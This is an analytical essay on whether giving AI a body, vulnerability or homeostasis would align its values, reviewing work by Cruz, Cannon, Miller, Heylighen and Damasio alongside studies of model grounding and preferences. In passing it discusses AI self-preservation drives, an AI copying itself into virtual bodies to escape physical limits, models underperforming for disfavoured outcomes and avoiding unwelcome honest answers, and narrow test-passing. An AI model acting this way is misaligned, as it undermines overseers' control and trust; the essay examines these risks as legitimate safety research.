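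Cruz has two replies to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. First, he accepts that a superb planner could in principle have any goal, including counting grains of sand, but he thinks real agents will probably end up with values like ours because sharing a physical and social world constrains them so much. This is a fair point about the limits of arguing from mere possibility, but whether it succeeds depends on his other premises. Second, he argues that people would not see a machine as intelligent if its goals were too alien. In his view, it might pursue those goals cleverly but would lack the kind of intelligence that dogs have.

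That second reply changes the subject. The planning skill that Bostrom calls intelligence is what would make a hostile machine dangerous. If such a machine could outplan every government on Earth, it would be dangerous whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

In a footnote, Cruz makes the first premise easier to satisfy by allowing for future AIs that live in a virtual world with no literal bodies. For his purposes, perceiving and thinking as if one had a body is equivalent to having one, so a simulated robot in a simulated city would do as well as a real one. Even the simulated robot seems unnecessary, since scarcity, cooperation and culture don't depend on limbs. A software agent with a fixed computing budget, which divides its work with other agents and writes code for human engineers to maintain, already meets all three conditions without a body of any kind.

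### The enactivist version

In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Cannon, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that the body has a role that a simulation could not so easily fill. He starts from the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Similarly, a machine told to solve climate change might do so by getting rid of humans. Most researchers try to prevent this by specifying the goal better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would instead leave the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it keeps asking and lets them switch it off. Cannon thinks both approaches leave out the ability to recognise what is relevant.

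Enactivists trace that ability to life itself. A living cell makes the components that in turn make the cell, a process they call autopoiesis, or self-production. To keep going, it must let some substances through its membrane and keep others out. Some things therefore matter to a cell, in the sense that its survival depends on telling them apart. Cannon builds his argument on this idea:

1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
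2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
4. If an AI and humans were similar kinds of being, they would therefore share values.

He concludes that designers should make AI as similar to humans in kind as possible, using the four Es as a rough checklist. Cannon takes "enactive" to mean being a precarious, living, metabolic system. A body in this sense can fail and needs maintenance, so a program that only perceived the world as if it had a body would presumably not qualify.

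The problem is in the fourth step. Two shipwrecked sailors are the same kind of being, and each values his own life. If the lifeboat has one place left, that similarity is why they are in conflict. On the enactivist account, a self-maintaining being's first concern is its own continuation, so a machine built this way could end up in the sailors' position.

Cannon acknowledges part of this problem when he points out that humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons, so similarity guarantees nothing. He makes the more limited claim that a similar being would at least be trying to solve the right problem. That would be an advantage over a system that grants requests literally, as happened with King Midas's wish. But current language models, which have no metabolism, already infer most of what people leave unsaid in their requests.

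### What models without bodies can do

Cruz's first premise has become much harder to defend since 2019. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely in software, double about every 3.6 months.

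Models without bodies have also solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed in November and was found with the help of AI.

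Cruz's concept of "isolated cognition" offers an answer to the example of mathematics. The term refers to intelligence that works only in closed and tidy domains, such as chess or logic, and he doesn't count it as real intelligence. AI models are indeed weaker at tasks where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

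The missing ingredient is probably not a body, though, since researchers design evaluations sitting at a desk. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a simpler explanation. Developers have improved models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but badly where success is vague or slow to confirm.

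Some AI researchers still defend something close to Cruz's premise. In *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards general intelligence, because language models learn from a fixed collection of data and cannot properly care about the truth. They cite a 1963 experiment in which one kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another could only watch. Both saw the same things, but only the kitten in control developed normal vision.

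The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to act in order to learn to see. But Paolo and colleagues count anything as embodied if it perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from the result. One of their examples is an intelligent router that manages traffic on a telecommunications network. By that definition, a software agent that keeps learning from its work would also be embodied, so the premise has little to do with bodies.

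The first premise already looks mostly wrong as a prediction about what machines without bodies could not do. Cruz could defend it by making a body, or a dog's feel for company, part of the definition of full intelligence. But a machine could then be dangerous without being fully intelligent, and his argument would offer no reassurance about such a machine.

### What they still lack

People seem to learn some things through their bodies that models have learned less well. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words. Some ratings concerned emotion or imagery, such as how exciting a flower is. Others concerned the senses or movement, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving one's torso.

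The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings differed more from an individual person's than people's ratings differed from one another's. They found no sign of a gap in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven dimensions that didn't directly concern the senses or movement, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 had also improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely connected with sight, so the images seem to have made up for some of what the model lacked.

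The dimension most relevant to values is probably how good or bad people consider a thing to be. On this dimension, even GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, had a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models did much worse on questions such as what the torso has to do with a flower. Qiu (2025) likewise reports that structured, human-like concepts can emerge purely from predicting language.

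Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a similar task with 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, one of which was morality. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76. The ceiling was about 0.89 because people don't fully agree with one another. Larger models did better, although sensory ratings still lagged well behind in the two small models that the researchers examined most closely. The two studies used different ratings, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the models have improved.

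A different test showed a much larger gap. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, the models gave more verbal associations than people do, and fewer feelings and other inner states. A person asked about "art" might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The best model's correlation with the human pattern was only 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better.

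The models can describe how a word relates to emotion when asked, but emotion comes up less often in their answers when they aren't asked about it. This is a little like the psychopathic offenders in Meffert's study, who seemed to share other people's feelings mainly when the researchers asked them to. The comparison is limited because word associations are very different from conduct. Still, it suggests that testing whether a model takes feelings into account unprompted would be more useful than testing whether it can describe them correctly.

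People are also very good at recognising human movement. If someone walks in the dark with small lights on their joints, viewers can recognise a person from the lights alone. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) made displays of this kind from 228 recordings of actions such as dancing, sweeping and shaking hands, and asked models to choose the right description from three. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 37.6% for single figures and 35.1% for pairs, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People scored about 93%.

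Only two people took the test, and the models saw eight small frames from each recording, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers presented the displays. Models had also improved quickly. In Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues' *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 misidentified a figure made of dots as a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, though it could still fail when the figure was slightly rotated, and the researchers expect better training and design to overcome these limitations.

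They still maintain that models lack bodily experience, and Kadambi presents the mistake about the dots as a sign of this in McNulty's *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (2026). Two other findings make that explanation less convincing. Newborn babies are already attuned to moving dots of this kind before they have walked or danced, so the ability may owe more to inheritance than to experience. Models also have trouble with motion that doesn't involve bodies. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people identified how a camera was moving 98% of the time, while eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, with chance at 16.7%. The models may just be bad at following changes from one frame to the next. The best-known models in both tests date from 2025, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

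### From scarcity to morality

Even if Cruz is right about the first premise and every advanced AI has a body, it does not follow that scarcity and the need for cooperation lead to morality. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes started from similar conditions and concluded that two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. He thought people would live in a state of war unless a common power kept them in check.

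Cruz partly concedes this. He writes that when two agents need the same resource, the outcome can be "literal conflict or deception", or they can divide the resource, or one of them can change its goal. Each outcome requires the agents to take each other into account, but a general does that with an enemy too. In simulations, agents that need food to survive help one another under some conditions and attack under others.

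Cooperation looks like a better basis for morality, but it depends on individuals needing one another. Cruz says that an individual who could achieve all its desires alone would not need shared values. People rarely come close to that, because they get ill, grow old and can do only a few things well. An advanced AI might come much closer, especially if it could run copies of itself as partners. Cruz's argument is therefore least reassuring about the most powerful machines, the ones that worry Bostrom.

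Another difficulty emerges when Cruz compares his account with moral foundations theory, which is associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The theory bases human morality on intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, and traces care to the evolution of parenting. Cruz observes that an AI need not begin life helpless or have anyone to raise it, so these foundations might not carry over to machines. He regards his own three conditions as more basic. But care is surely the foundation that people would most want an AI to have, and without it Cruz's conditions are closer to rules for bargaining between parties who need each other.

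A machine like that would still be better than a sand-counter, because people could understand it and negotiate with it, which is much of what Cruz promises. But negotiation protects people only while they have something to offer or threaten with. Even if AIs vary no more than humans do, some could still be dangerous, because human values have ranged from those of saints to those of Genghis Khan. Humanity has survived the worst of them partly because no one person is vastly stronger than everyone else or lives for very long.

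### Learning values from text

Language models meet Cruz's third condition, a shared culture, in a way that he doesn't discuss. They learn from an enormous amount of writing by people with bodies, full of promises, quarrels, apologies and advice. This gives the models knowledge of human values. Developers then train them further in the hope that they will act on those values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how well this works, from experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Anthropic's "constitution", which sets out how Claude should act and why.

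The transfer from advising other people to the model's own conduct is interesting because a model might easily have learned to give good advice while continuing to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model directly on cases like those in the test. That improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so the model had apparently learned little more than how to behave in that kind of case.

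Anthropic's own researchers don't consider the problem solved. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious weakness because the situations that matter most may be very different from anything in training.

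A supporter of embodiment could say that we should expect this of values without a body behind them. Paolo and colleagues argue similarly that current methods produce systems that feel mechanical, and that aligning an embodied agent would be more natural, like raising a child or training a pet. In practice, they say, it would mean defining goals that reflect human values, which they consider easier than editing huge amounts of data. But Cannon's whole case rests on how badly defining a goal can go, as it did for King Midas. Paolo and colleagues themselves expect embodied systems to still need oversight and guidelines.

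There is also no evidence that values acquired through a body generalise better in machines. Nobody has raised a robot among people and then compared its conduct in unfamiliar situations with that of a model trained on text. Training on text has partly succeeded, though it has a known weakness, and so far only argument supports Cruz's approach. Training also aims to instil consideration for people directly, whereas Cruz expects it to develop from an agent's need to get along.

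### Whether a body would limit a machine's power

A body might also make AI safer by making it weaker. The LessWrong essay *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* proposes that bodies are a kind of natural safety feature. Senses confine a creature's experience to one place and a manageable scale, and muscles add a delay between wanting something and doing it. To move a cup, a person must send signals along nerves, contract muscles and overcome the cup's inertia. The essay warns that an AI spread across a network, with no single body, might act almost instantly and on a far larger scale.

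This argument has an advantage over Cruz's because it doesn't need the machine to have good values. The usual reply is that software can move. Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, makes this point in a comment on the LessWrong post *A philosophical argument against "the AI-fear"*, which discusses an essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao. Even if an AI could become capable only by training in a robot body, Byrnes argues, it could then copy its mind into an AI with a similar virtual body in a simulated environment, and from then on it would need only computing power. He adds that training in a body doesn't ensure that the AI won't want to harm people.

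Cruz's footnote strengthens this reply. If perceiving the world as if embodied is as good as having a body, a copy in a virtual body would keep everything Cruz thinks intelligence requires but lose the weight, slowness and single location that were supposed to limit the machine.

Cannon's proposal would preserve more of these limits, because a machine with something like a metabolism could not simply abandon it. He recognises that the more an AI resembles a human, the more it loses the advantages of a tireless machine. Companies build AI largely for those advantages, so they would have little reason to give them up unless someone made them. An engineer who wanted only the safety could instead tie an AI to one particular piece of hardware, so that copies would not run anywhere else. That would restrict the AI's power whether or not it had a humanlike body.

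## Miller's argument that human bodies have values of their own

In *Brain-over-body biases, and the embodied value problem in AI alignment*, a 2022 essay, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, asks what AI would have to know and respect about human bodies. He argues that alignment researchers have concentrated on the brain, because they study what people say they want or what their choices reveal. In his view, the rest of the body has goals of its own. It keeps blood sugar and temperature within limits, destroys cells that are turning cancerous and fights infections. People are mostly unaware of this work and can't report it. Miller points out that they had to dissect corpses to learn anatomy. An AI that gave people everything they asked for could therefore still fail to serve them.

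### The brain's share of the body

By Miller's count, an AI aligned only with brains would leave about 99% of the body unrepresented. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass (1.3 kg out of 70), has two main cell types out of about 200 (1%), and contains roughly 0.5% of the body's cells. If organs could vote in proportion to such figures, the brain would get between 0.5% and 2% of the vote.

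These figures measure amounts of tissue, which don't indicate how many interests a body has. Someone who gains ten kilograms of fat hasn't acquired new values for an AI to respect. Weighting by number of cells would favour red blood cells, which make up more than four-fifths of the total. Other measures favour the brain. It uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an atlas that Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published in 2023 distinguishes more than 3,000 types of brain cell, although classifying cells elsewhere in the body as finely would reveal more types there too.

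Judging by the count, much of what goes on in a person never reaches speech or deliberate choice. But some of this activity happens in the brain itself, where the hypothalamus regulates temperature and the brainstem controls breathing, mostly without anyone noticing. The gut has a nervous system of 200 to 600 million neurons, compared with about 300 million in a pigeon's brain, and is capable of simple learning. Miller doesn't know whether the gut is sentient, but thinks its goals might matter either way.

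### The self-driving car

Miller's most concrete example is a self-driving car that is about to crash. Its computer works in milliseconds, so it has time to choose among many ways of steering, braking and inflating the airbags, each of which would injure the people inside differently. To make that choice, the car needs a detailed model of what particular impacts do to particular bodies, because knowing that passengers would rather live than die is little help. As a professor, Miller would want the car to protect his eyes, brain and hands, because he reads, thinks and types for a living. A dancer might care more about knees, ankles and spine, and a parent might want the car to protect the baby in the back seat first.

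The example is good evidence that some machines need to know a lot of physiology, but weaker evidence that bodies have values of their own. The car can use physiology to predict that a certain impact would crush a hand. However, the reason to protect this passenger's hands before his knees is that he wants to keep typing. That preference comes from his brain, where alignment researchers were already looking for human values.

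### Biological function and value

Miller explains how a body could have goals by comparing it to a thermostat, which in a sense has the goal of keeping a house within a range of temperatures, although it feels nothing. Homeostasis works in much the same way, except that evolution set the range. The obvious objection is that regulating something is different from valuing it. The lungs and kidneys keep blood slightly alkaline, but perhaps no person or organ values alkaline blood.

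In a reply to a reader, Miller distinguished teleology, or projecting purposes onto lifeless matter, from teleonomy, or recognising adaptations that evolved because they helped with survival and reproduction. He insisted that biological purposes are "not just in the mind of the beholder". That is right, but it shows only that functions are real, and the objection doesn't depend on denying that. One function of the immune system is to attack foreign tissue, including a transplanted kidney. Doctors suppress this attack with drugs, and nobody thinks they are overruling a legitimate preference.

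*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own. The thermostat comparison blurs this distinction. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target, but a person sets that target. Enactivists hold that an organism has standards of its own because it has to maintain itself. This only partly supports Miller. The whole organism maintains itself, so the standards would belong to the person rather than to a kidney.

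Miller's best reply would be to base the argument on interests instead of values. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure has an interest in lowering it, even if they have never thought about their arteries. Alignment covers what people have reason to want as well as what they actually want, so an AI that ignored such interests would be badly aligned. This version doesn't require organs to value anything, because the interests belong to the person and the state of the organs is evidence about those interests. That evidence matters most for people who can't express preferences, such as babies and patients in a coma, because an AI that learns only from what people say and choose would learn almost nothing about their interests.

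### When people overrule their bodies

Miller raises the possibility that AI should serve the genes in the testes and ovaries, for which the rest of the body is a disposable vehicle. Hardly anyone, including most parents, would want that from an AI. Reproduction is as clear a biological function as any, yet people deliberately prevent it whenever they use contraception, and an AI that promoted it against their wishes would be dangerous. As *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out, people do not try to spread their genes as widely as possible, though many care a great deal about children.

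Miller thinks that whether an AI should side with a person's body or their stated wishes depends on the case. He thinks people might want an AI to respect a dying patient's wish to stop suffering, even while the patient's body is still working to survive. With an anorexic teenager or a suicidal student, he thinks the AI might do better to side with the body. He gives no rule for telling these cases apart. The natural one is to ask what the person would endorse on reflection, if starvation or despair weren't distorting their judgement. Many people who survive a suicidal crisis are later glad that they did. But this rule makes the person's considered judgement the final authority, and the body's needs become one of the things they judge.

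Miller also asks whether an AI should serve the brain's preference for donuts or the body's need for leafy greens. One reader wondered whether an advanced AI could avoid the choice by inventing greens that taste like donuts, and perhaps it could. But the conflict isn't really between brain and body. The craving for donuts comes from an evolved taste for sugar, which is as bodily as the need for greens, and the resolution to eat greens often comes from reading about nutrition.

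*Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* describes a similar conflict involving alcohol. People's preferences change when they're drunk, but an AI can't simply ignore the drunken preferences, because people often drink to lower their inhibitions. In both cases a person's preferences conflict, and knowing which organ each preference came from doesn't settle which should prevail.

### Learning about bodies without having one

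Miller's argument doesn't require the AI itself to have a body. He wants it to understand blood pressure, joints and immune defences, and it could learn a lot about them from medical texts.

Miller could reasonably reply that texts contain only what medicine has already discovered. Until the 1980s, for example, doctors did not know that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers. He could also reply that an AI can't learn from a textbook what is happening in a particular patient's blood this morning, which is why he suggests that alignment might need biomedical sensors. He also told a commenter that having an AI learn values implicitly does not settle which values it should learn. Unless developers consider the whole range of human values, they can't test whether their methods work for all of them.

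These replies show that AI needs better data, but Miller goes further. He argues that alignment will fail if the body's values are crucial and researchers build human-level AI before they understand the body in fine detail. That standard is too high, since doctors have always looked after patients whose bodies they only partly understood. In Miller's example, a martial artist tells a sparring robot to attack her as hard as it can. Even if the robot didn't know how much strain her elbow could take, it might hold back or refuse to fight, as long as it cared about not hurting her.

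A machine could understand bodies perfectly and not care about them. Miller recalls a scene from *Terminator 2* in which a robot stitching up a woman's wounds agrees that its detailed files on human anatomy also make it a more efficient killer.

### Inherent values and acquired preferences

Heylighen (2026) says in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that current AI lacks the kind of value from which caring begins in living things. Like Cannon, he starts from autopoiesis, the process by which living things produce themselves. He thinks all value originates in the difference between conditions that sustain this process and conditions that threaten it. *OpenLife* (2026) traces this idea back to the cybernetics of the 1950s.

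Evolution has given animals internal substitutes for natural selection, which steer them away from dangers that could kill them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these substitutes vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Pain makes a person pull back from a thorn bush, and imagining the pain beforehand lets them avoid the bush altogether. Heylighen calls the values that such mechanisms provide inherent values.

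A language model has no comparable process to keep going. A data centre's staff and equipment supply its electricity and cooling, and Heylighen says that if the supply failed, the model would do nothing to restore it. Developers and users select models for their usefulness. Human writing and feedback give a model only what he calls "acquired preferences", which a prompt must activate. Adding a robot body with sensors and limbs would not change this, because the body would be mostly inert material that needs only a charged battery.

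Heylighen finds this reassuring, because a system with no drive to survive or compete has no reason of its own to dominate people. He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, since they absorb values along with knowledge. In his view, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He adds that a machine with one rigid goal would have too many possibilities to consider. Even a 60-turn chess game with 30 possible moves per turn allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

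Chess is a poor example for Miller's argument because chess programs have a single rigid goal and still beat every human player. They examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves by estimating which positions are promising, and that method doesn't require human values. The lack of an inherent drive for self-protection is also less reassuring than it sounds because, as Bostrom pointed out, a machine could protect itself as a means to some other goal.

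### Whether the origin of a preference matters

Heylighen thinks that acquired preferences are less persistent and forceful than inherent ones. Nobody can argue a person out of thirst, for example, and it keeps coming back until they drink.

An experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) seems to support this. It tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, so consistently that rankings fitted to their choices predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. AI judges, who did not know which outcome was at stake, picked the entry written for the more preferred outcome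 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges picked those entries 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

However, the models' work did suffer when winning would fund something harmful, of a kind that developers had probably trained them to oppose. The judges picked those entries over ones with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. This aversion to harm didn't come from a body any more than the ranking of countries did. Perhaps a preference's effect on the work depends on how thoroughly training instils it, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

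Preferences also seem to guide models more when they are choosing what to do next. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models preferred the shorter version of a task more strongly when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

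Wang and colleagues measured only what the models tended to choose, so the results don't show that models get bored. But they fit poorly with Heylighen's view that selection for usefulness shapes what models prefer. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so an aversion to it is hard to explain as something users wanted.

Models also often fail to act on the values they profess. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports, based on 4,941 scenarios, that this happens even when models reason explicitly before they act. But *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that in people, as in ten leading models, the values endorsed had only a limited match with the values shown in particular decisions. People have all the hunger and pain that Heylighen's theory could require, and these don't make them reliably honest or fair. The body seems to give force mainly to values that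 serve it. Acquired preferences can also be very durable. Someone who gives up meat after reading a book may avoid it for life, despite still liking the taste.

It is still useful to know where a preference came from, because its origin indicates where it is likely to fail. People evolved a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and that taste serves them badly where donuts are cheap. Similarly, a model's preferences may fail in situations unlike its training. Evolution doesn't guarantee that values are good, and Dale and Saad examine arguments that treat the evolutionary origin of values as a reason to doubt them.

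Inherent values could also make a machine more dangerous. Heylighen warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, natural selection might give them values that conflict with human ones, and they might compete with people for electricity. He finds it reassuring that AI lacks a drive to maintain itself, but engineers who build machines that must maintain themselves would be trying to create that drive.

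### What a copied brain would leave behind

Miller observes that people who hope to upload their minds usually want to emulate the whole brain but not the whole body. If he is right, even a perfect copy of a brain would omit some human interests. It would keep the preferences the person could state and the brain's unconscious targets for things like body temperature, but not the workings of the gut, the immune system or the other organs.

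How much would be lost depends on whether these are values in their own right or interests of the person. If they are interests of the person, many would no longer apply, because software has no organs to protect. Whether the copy would need a simulated body to function is a separate question. Miller says that if minds ran on orbiting servers, the servers would be their new bodies, with needs that might differ greatly from what the minds wanted. A copied person might depend on good cybersecurity and a solvent hosting company, which human instincts did not evolve to protect.

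The greater risk may be to people who still have bodies. An AI made from a copied brain might remember being hungry and ill, but it could no longer be either. Miller thinks people who work mainly with their brains already undervalue the body. If such copies had power over everyone else, their preferences could be a poor guide to what people with bodies need.

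## Machines with vulnerable bodies: the proposal of Damasio and colleagues

Heylighen is reassured that AI has no drive to keep itself going. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, sees the lack of such a drive as the problem with AI. Cooperman (2026), in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, quotes Damasio's remark in his latest book that artificial minds "have nothing to lose". Damasio and various colleagues want to build machines that do have something to lose, hoping they will care what happens to themselves and eventually to others.

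The proposal has changed over three papers. In 2019 it was a design for soft robots that regulate their own condition. The 2023 version made empathy a separate requirement. The 2025 version is a general argument that an agent trying to stay alive for a long time among others doing the same will have reason to look after those others.

### Robots that regulate themselves

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio criticize engineers for usually treating intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals these are. A chess program plays to win because somebody built it to, and nothing bad happens to it if it loses. Man and Damasio want a machine to have a "meta-goal" of its own, self-preservation, as living things do.

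Such a robot might track its charge, its temperature and the state of its skin, each with a safe range. Leaving that range would count as bad for the robot and returning to it as good. Man and Damasio regard this kind of evaluation as the equivalent of feeling, because they think feelings do the same job in animals: they reflect how well the body is doing and steer behaviour accordingly.

The body is soft so that the robot can learn more about its own condition. Soft material bends, stretches and tears gradually, and sensors inside it can detect each stage, whereas a steel arm may snap with little warning. The US patent *Machines with feeling analogues* (Damasio and Man, 2024) describes a flexible housing with sensors and actuators. In the application, *Design of Machines with Feeling Analogues* (2021), a neural network would take in data about the housing and its surroundings.

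A reader of SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) pointed out that a device already does a little of this when it switches to power saving on a low battery. The blog's author replied that this is only a reflex. It would come closer to feeling if the machine factored the low battery into its predictions.

The safety argument doesn't require the robot to be conscious. In passages that Nerdist quotes, Man and Damasio expect "better-behaved autonomy" from robots that merely act as if they had feelings. *Artificial consciousness* describes a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. It also describes proposals for machines that are conscious but don't suffer. These would be hard to combine with Damasio's proposal, which relies partly on bad states to make the machine look after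 itself.

The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns also worried about giving AI a survival instinct. Man and Damasio, as quoted on the blog, answer that a robot with feelings need not be dangerous, provided it can also "know about the feelings of others". They suggest two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy".

Knowing about others' feelings is too weak a safeguard, since a con artist knows about them too. The two rules can also conflict. A robot sitting with a frightened patient, with 5% of its charge left, could stay or go and plug itself in. The rules don't determine which it should do, so a designer would have to decide.

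### Adding empathy

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, partly fix the first problem. They object that research on artificial empathy has concentrated on working out what people feel and performing a suitable response, and has neglected affect, the part of empathy in which one person's distress moves another. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that only making AI both vulnerable and fully empathic can prevent it. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio's description of the aim, which is for the machine to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

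Other writers have made the comparison with psychopaths. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi quotes Jack Abbott, a prisoner who wrote that he knew certain emotions "only through words", which is also how a language model knows them. But psychopaths are dangerous because they both lack concern for others and want things for themselves, such as money, excitement or revenge. If Heylighen is right, a language model has no such selfish wants. A robot with a strong drive to protect itself and faulty empathy would resemble a psychopath much more closely than a chatbot does. Self-protection is probably easier to build than empathy, so an engineer could succeed only with self-protection and make the kind of machine that Christov-Moore and colleagues fear.

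Crable describes one way to connect the halves. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good actions would steady it. But lying doesn't make a robot overheat, so designers would have to decide which actions count as bad and link them to the variables. The moral content would then come from the designers, as it does when they train a model with rewards, and the body would add little.

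Even real affective empathy has drawbacks. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, notes that sharing another's pain can make people favour their own group, or relieve their own discomfort instead of helping. For example, a visitor who can't bear a patient's groans may leave the room. Deliberately taking the other person's perspective can correct for some of this, so cognitive empathy is still necessary, even though Christov-Moore and colleagues find it insufficient.

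Some researchers also defend performed empathy. People tend to hold back from expressing empathy for strangers, but ChatGPT did not in tests for *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). Such expressions could benefit someone lonely, but they are weak evidence of how a chatbot would act, because it gives up nothing by saying kind words.

A robot might instead acquire empathy gradually. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) adopts Damasio's account of distress as a threat to homeostasis and argues that authentic empathy would require a humanlike history of experience. This fits the developmental version of embodied cognition, which the experiments on adults did not rule out. Because someone would have to raise the robot, the project would also take much longer.

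### From staying alive to caring

The 2023 paper treats empathy as something to add to a vulnerable machine. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to show that concern for others can grow out of vulnerability itself. Damasio is again a co-author. The argument has five steps:

1. An embodied agent is part of its environment, so the environment can change how it senses, decides and acts.
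2. Unless it does something to prevent it, the agent drifts towards states that it cannot leave.
3. To persist, it must therefore keep maintaining itself.
4. Over a long and uncertain future, the best way to do that is to keep many options open and under its control, which means seeking empowerment.
5. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so it must learn how they work, and it will often do best by protecting them.

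Christov-Moore and colleagues name the first two conditions "being-in-the-world" and "being-towards-death", after the philosopher Martin Heidegger, but define them in terms of reinforcement learning. An agent consists of sensors, a policy that turns observations into decisions, and actuators that carry the decisions out. It is "sensitive" to anything that changes how these parts work. For example, a simulated animal is sensitive to food if its eyesight fades when it hasn't eaten, but a chess program isn't sensitive to losing its pieces, because the loss doesn't damage its code. The soft skin proposed in 2019 is no longer essential, because a simulation can have the same structure.

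A terminal state is one from which the agent can reach no other state. Programmers often use the term for the end of a game, after which the computer starts a new one, but here the agent cannot restart. Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the present condition of its sensors, policy and actuators. Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in those parts make a terminal state more likely. A robot that loses a wheel far from its charger keeps its integrity if it can still limp back, but loses its integrity if its battery is now certain to run out on the way, even though the motor is still running.

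Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Putting the lid back on a jar takes little of either, while restoring a jar that has smashed on the floor takes far more. At a terminal state, the amount needed becomes infinite. An embodied agent therefore has to take its path into account, since some early mistakes permanently rule out some later options.

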